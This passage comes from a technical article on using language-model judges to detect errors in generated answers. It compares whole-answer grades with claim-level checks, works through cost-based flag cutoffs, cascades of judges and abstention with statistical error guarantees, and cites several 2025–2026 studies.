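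Whole-answer judges are more likely to miss an incorrect answer when it contains only one error. The Perplexity model caught 57% of the *RAGTruth* answers with one marked span and 96% of those with three or more. Much of that gap would arise even if the model detected each error equally well, because a 57% chance of detecting each of three errors gives a 92% chance of detecting at least one. The weakness is much smaller in GPT-6 Sol, the stronger judge, which caught 91% of the answers with one marked span.

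#### Confidence in a whole-answer verdict

GPT-6 Sol also had to state a probability for its verdict, without an explanation. It gave at least 0.9 confidence to 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. The other 12% of decisions were about three times as likely to be wrong, so its confidence was somewhat informative. But a second judge that saw only that 12% could correct at most 31% of the errors.

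The decision models were mostly less overconfident than GPT-6 Sol. Cloudflare's model, clef, gave at least 0.9 confidence to 25% of its decisions, and those decisions included 10% of its errors. The comparison isn't exact, because the decision models return label probabilities while GPT-6 Sol writes its own estimate. Liu and colleagues also used only one prompt per task, and adding a warning about overconfidence to the prompt might have improved GPT-6 Sol's figures.

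### One grade against claim-by-claim scoring

A good grade should fall as an answer gets worse. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether grades do this, using 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a correct answer from Wikipedia. They had a model write five versions of each answer. The first was an accurate paraphrase, and each later version kept the errors of the one before it and added more.

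In the first method, a judge compared each version with the correct answer and gave it a grade from 1 to 5. In the second, finer-grained method, a program called RAGAS split both texts into claims, checked which claims matched, and calculated an F1 score. A variant used an open-weight model to split the text and a small entailment model to check the claims.

Gharsallah and colleagues used two statistics to measure how closely the scores followed the number of steps. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures how well a method orders the versions. A perfect method would get −1 on both, because its scores should fall as errors increase.

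| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| One grade | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claims | Gemma 3 12B with the entailment model | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claims | Llama 3.3 70B with the entailment model | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claims | GPT-4o mini (RAGAS) | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Most of these rows aren't comparable, because the models differ as well as the methods. GPT-4o mini wasn't tested with single-grade scoring, and the two Gemma models differ in size. Only Llama 3.3 70B was tested with both methods, and its Pearson correlation was 0.09 higher and its Kendall's tau 0.08 higher with claim-based scoring. Both gains are larger than the uncertainty in the figures, though the entailment model may account for some of the improvement.

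The test also suits methods that count errors, because it makes answers worse by changing more facts at each step, and a claim-based score falls with every changed fact. In one example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The first altered version moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, the second also changes the year to 1781, and the third describes the holiday as "an unofficial event". Only the last replaces British rule with Spanish rule. Since the first three still answer the question correctly, a judge that gave them all high grades would be grading relevance sensibly but would do badly on this test.

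The experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper and used even older models. They are good evidence that, with the same model, checking claims tracks the amount of error better than grading the whole answer from 1 to 5. They don't show which method better reflects an answer's usefulness.

### Choosing a cutoff from the costs

A score becomes useful when a program acts on it, and the right cutoff depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a flag has probability p of marking a real error. Raising it costs (1 − p) × F on average, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it out costs p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. The program should therefore raise the flag when

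p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. If both are equally bad, it is 0.5. The earlier cutoff of 0.75 comes from the same formula, with a false alarm three times as bad as a miss.

How much harm a mistake does depends on the action as well as the subject. Highlighting a correct phrase wastes a few seconds of an editor's time, so a cutoff of 0.2 makes sense for highlighting, and all three penicillin flags would pass it. Automatic deletion removes correct text when a flag is wrong, so it needs a higher cutoff. With calibrated scores, the same set of flags can be used for both.

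A program can also send a doubtful flag to a person. Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a miss 4, and a review 0.5, and that review always gives the right result. Review then has the lowest average penalty at scores between 0.125 and 0.5, where accepting or dismissing the flag automatically would each average more than 0.5. The program would accept the flags on the date and the drug, and send the Nobel clause, with its score of 0.40, to a person.

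The same formula can give different results for individual claims and for the whole answer. In the answer with 20 claims, no claim's probability of error comes near the cutoff of 0.2, so the program flags nothing. But if the errors are independent, the answer has a 46% chance of containing at least one, so a program that applied the same cutoff to the whole answer would withhold it. Both decisions can be right, because withholding an answer and highlighting a claim have different consequences. For the same reason, a company that uses a 0.2 cutoff for claims shouldn't simply reuse it for whole answers.

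The choice of judge also depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss counts four times as much, GPT-6 Sol's weighted errors on *RAGTruth* total about 720 and the Perplexity model's about 1,240. In the earlier example, where only 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, the Perplexity model does better, with a total of about 155 against 280 for GPT-6 Sol. These totals assume that each judge keeps its original cutoff of 0.5. Lowering the Perplexity model's cutoff would probably catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

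### Asking a second judge

When a judge's confidence is low, a program can pass the answer to another judge. Liu and colleagues tested this with cascades of three decision models, ordered from most to least accurate. The first model passed a chosen share of the items, those with its lowest confidence scores, to the second and decided the others. The second did the same with the items it received, and the third decided the rest. None of the cascades included GPT-6 Sol.

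| Type of error | Best decision model | Cascade | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Invented or unverifiable | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Conflicts with the source | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.9% |

On the first three types, the cascade's balanced accuracy was 1.9–3.3 percentage points higher than its best member's, and it matched or beat GPT-6 Sol's at 1–3% of the cost. The cascade needed only 1.1–1.3 calls per item. Liu and colleagues used the same test data to choose what share of items to pass on, which favours the cascade, but choosing it on separate items lowered balanced accuracy by at most 0.52 points.

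A second judge that is less accurate overall can still improve a cascade's accuracy if it does better than the first judge on the items where the first has low confidence. Majority voting among the same three models was less accurate than the cascade on every type, because two weaker models can outvote the best one even when its confidence is high.

The cascade failed on self-contradictions and barely helped with broken instructions. The models' confidence was less reliable on both types of error, and they tended to make the same mistakes on self-contradictions. The obvious next step for both types is to pass uncertain items to GPT-6 Sol, though the study didn't test this.

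### Declining to judge

Sometimes the best result is no verdict. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, combine this option with a search for evidence and a statistical guarantee. The judge decides whether a short answer is correct, in up to three steps:

1. It gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the program accepts the verdict.
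2. Otherwise, the program searches the web with the question and shows the judge the top three results. If its new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the program accepts the new verdict.
3. Otherwise, the program abstains and leaves the answer for a person.

The uncertainty comes from p, the probability that the judge gives to "True" as its verdict:

uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

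It is highest when p is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the judge becomes sure either way.

#### What the guarantee covers

The user chooses a maximum error rate for accepted verdicts, such as 5%. The program tries pairs of thresholds on answers whose correctness is known. For each pair, it counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. This limit, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest rate that would have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. The program keeps the pair that accepts the most verdicts among those whose limit is within the user's maximum.

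For a maximum error rate of 5%, a pair of thresholds qualifies if it accepts at least 59 verdicts with no errors, 93 with one error or 124 with two. For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, there is at least a 95% chance that the true error rate is no higher than the bound. Badshah and colleagues prove that this still holds when verdicts can come from either step.

However, the proof doesn't fully cover how the program chooses its thresholds. Trying many pairs of thresholds on the same data makes it more likely that one pair will look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues also offer a stricter version that divides the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With 1,000 possible values for each threshold, there are a million pairs, and the number of error-free verdicts needed rises from 59 to 328.

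They tested the method on four sets of 2,000 questions, with four small judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They calibrated it on half of each set and tested it on the other half, with 100 random splits. The average error rate stayed at or below the chosen maximum for every combination of judge, question set and answering model. The price was the number of answers left without a verdict. This table shows the share that Qwen3-14B could judge when Qwen3-8B had written the answers:

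| Question set | Maximum error 5% | Maximum error 10% | Maximum error 20% | 20%, without searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 5% | 81% | 14% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 86% | 35% |

Searching made a large difference, but it raised the judge's uncertainty for 14–29% of answers across the tests. The second threshold helps to keep out weak verdicts in these cases. At a maximum error of 5%, these judges could assess few answers even with search results. A stronger judge should be able to accept more.

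The guarantee applies to the average error rate over accepted verdicts, so a particular kind of question can have a much higher error rate. It also depends on new answers resembling the calibration answers, and a change of judge or answering model requires new calibration. Changing search results are also a risk, but the error rates stayed within the chosen limits when the team repeated its searches on two question sets about three months later. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the labels for the main results by comparing answers with references, so the error rate measures disagreement with that model.

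The method could also set a cutoff for flags by limiting the share of false alarms among them. But the proof requires independent cases, and flags from the same answer are related. This limit also wouldn't cover missed errors.

### When one grade is the better tool

A single grade is enough when the decision concerns the whole answer and nobody will edit the text. Examples include choosing between two drafts, deciding whether to send an answer to a person, and comparing two models over thousands of answers. A grade also suits short questions with one right answer, since the faulty span would be the answer itself. When comparing models, it is also useful to measure the share of claims that are wrong, because the share of answers with any error tends to be higher for a model that writes more.

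Some faults can't be usefully tied to a particular span. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model ignored an instruction to write an answer without any spaces. Flagging every space would add nothing to the verdict that it broke the instruction. Another item says that a novel was written to keep a promise to a dying man, and later says that it resulted from a bet between friends. The text contradicts itself, but a judge can't tell which statement to flag without outside evidence. Omissions also leave no span to flag, though a grade for completeness can still account for the missing information.

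A cheap whole-answer grade can also determine which answers get a full span check, but the model doing the grading has to be good at finding isolated errors. Of the *RAGTruth* answers with exactly one marked span, 43% would have skipped the span check if the Perplexity model had screened them, and 9% if GPT-6 Sol had. These single-span answers are also the easiest for an editor to fix once the wrong words are marked.
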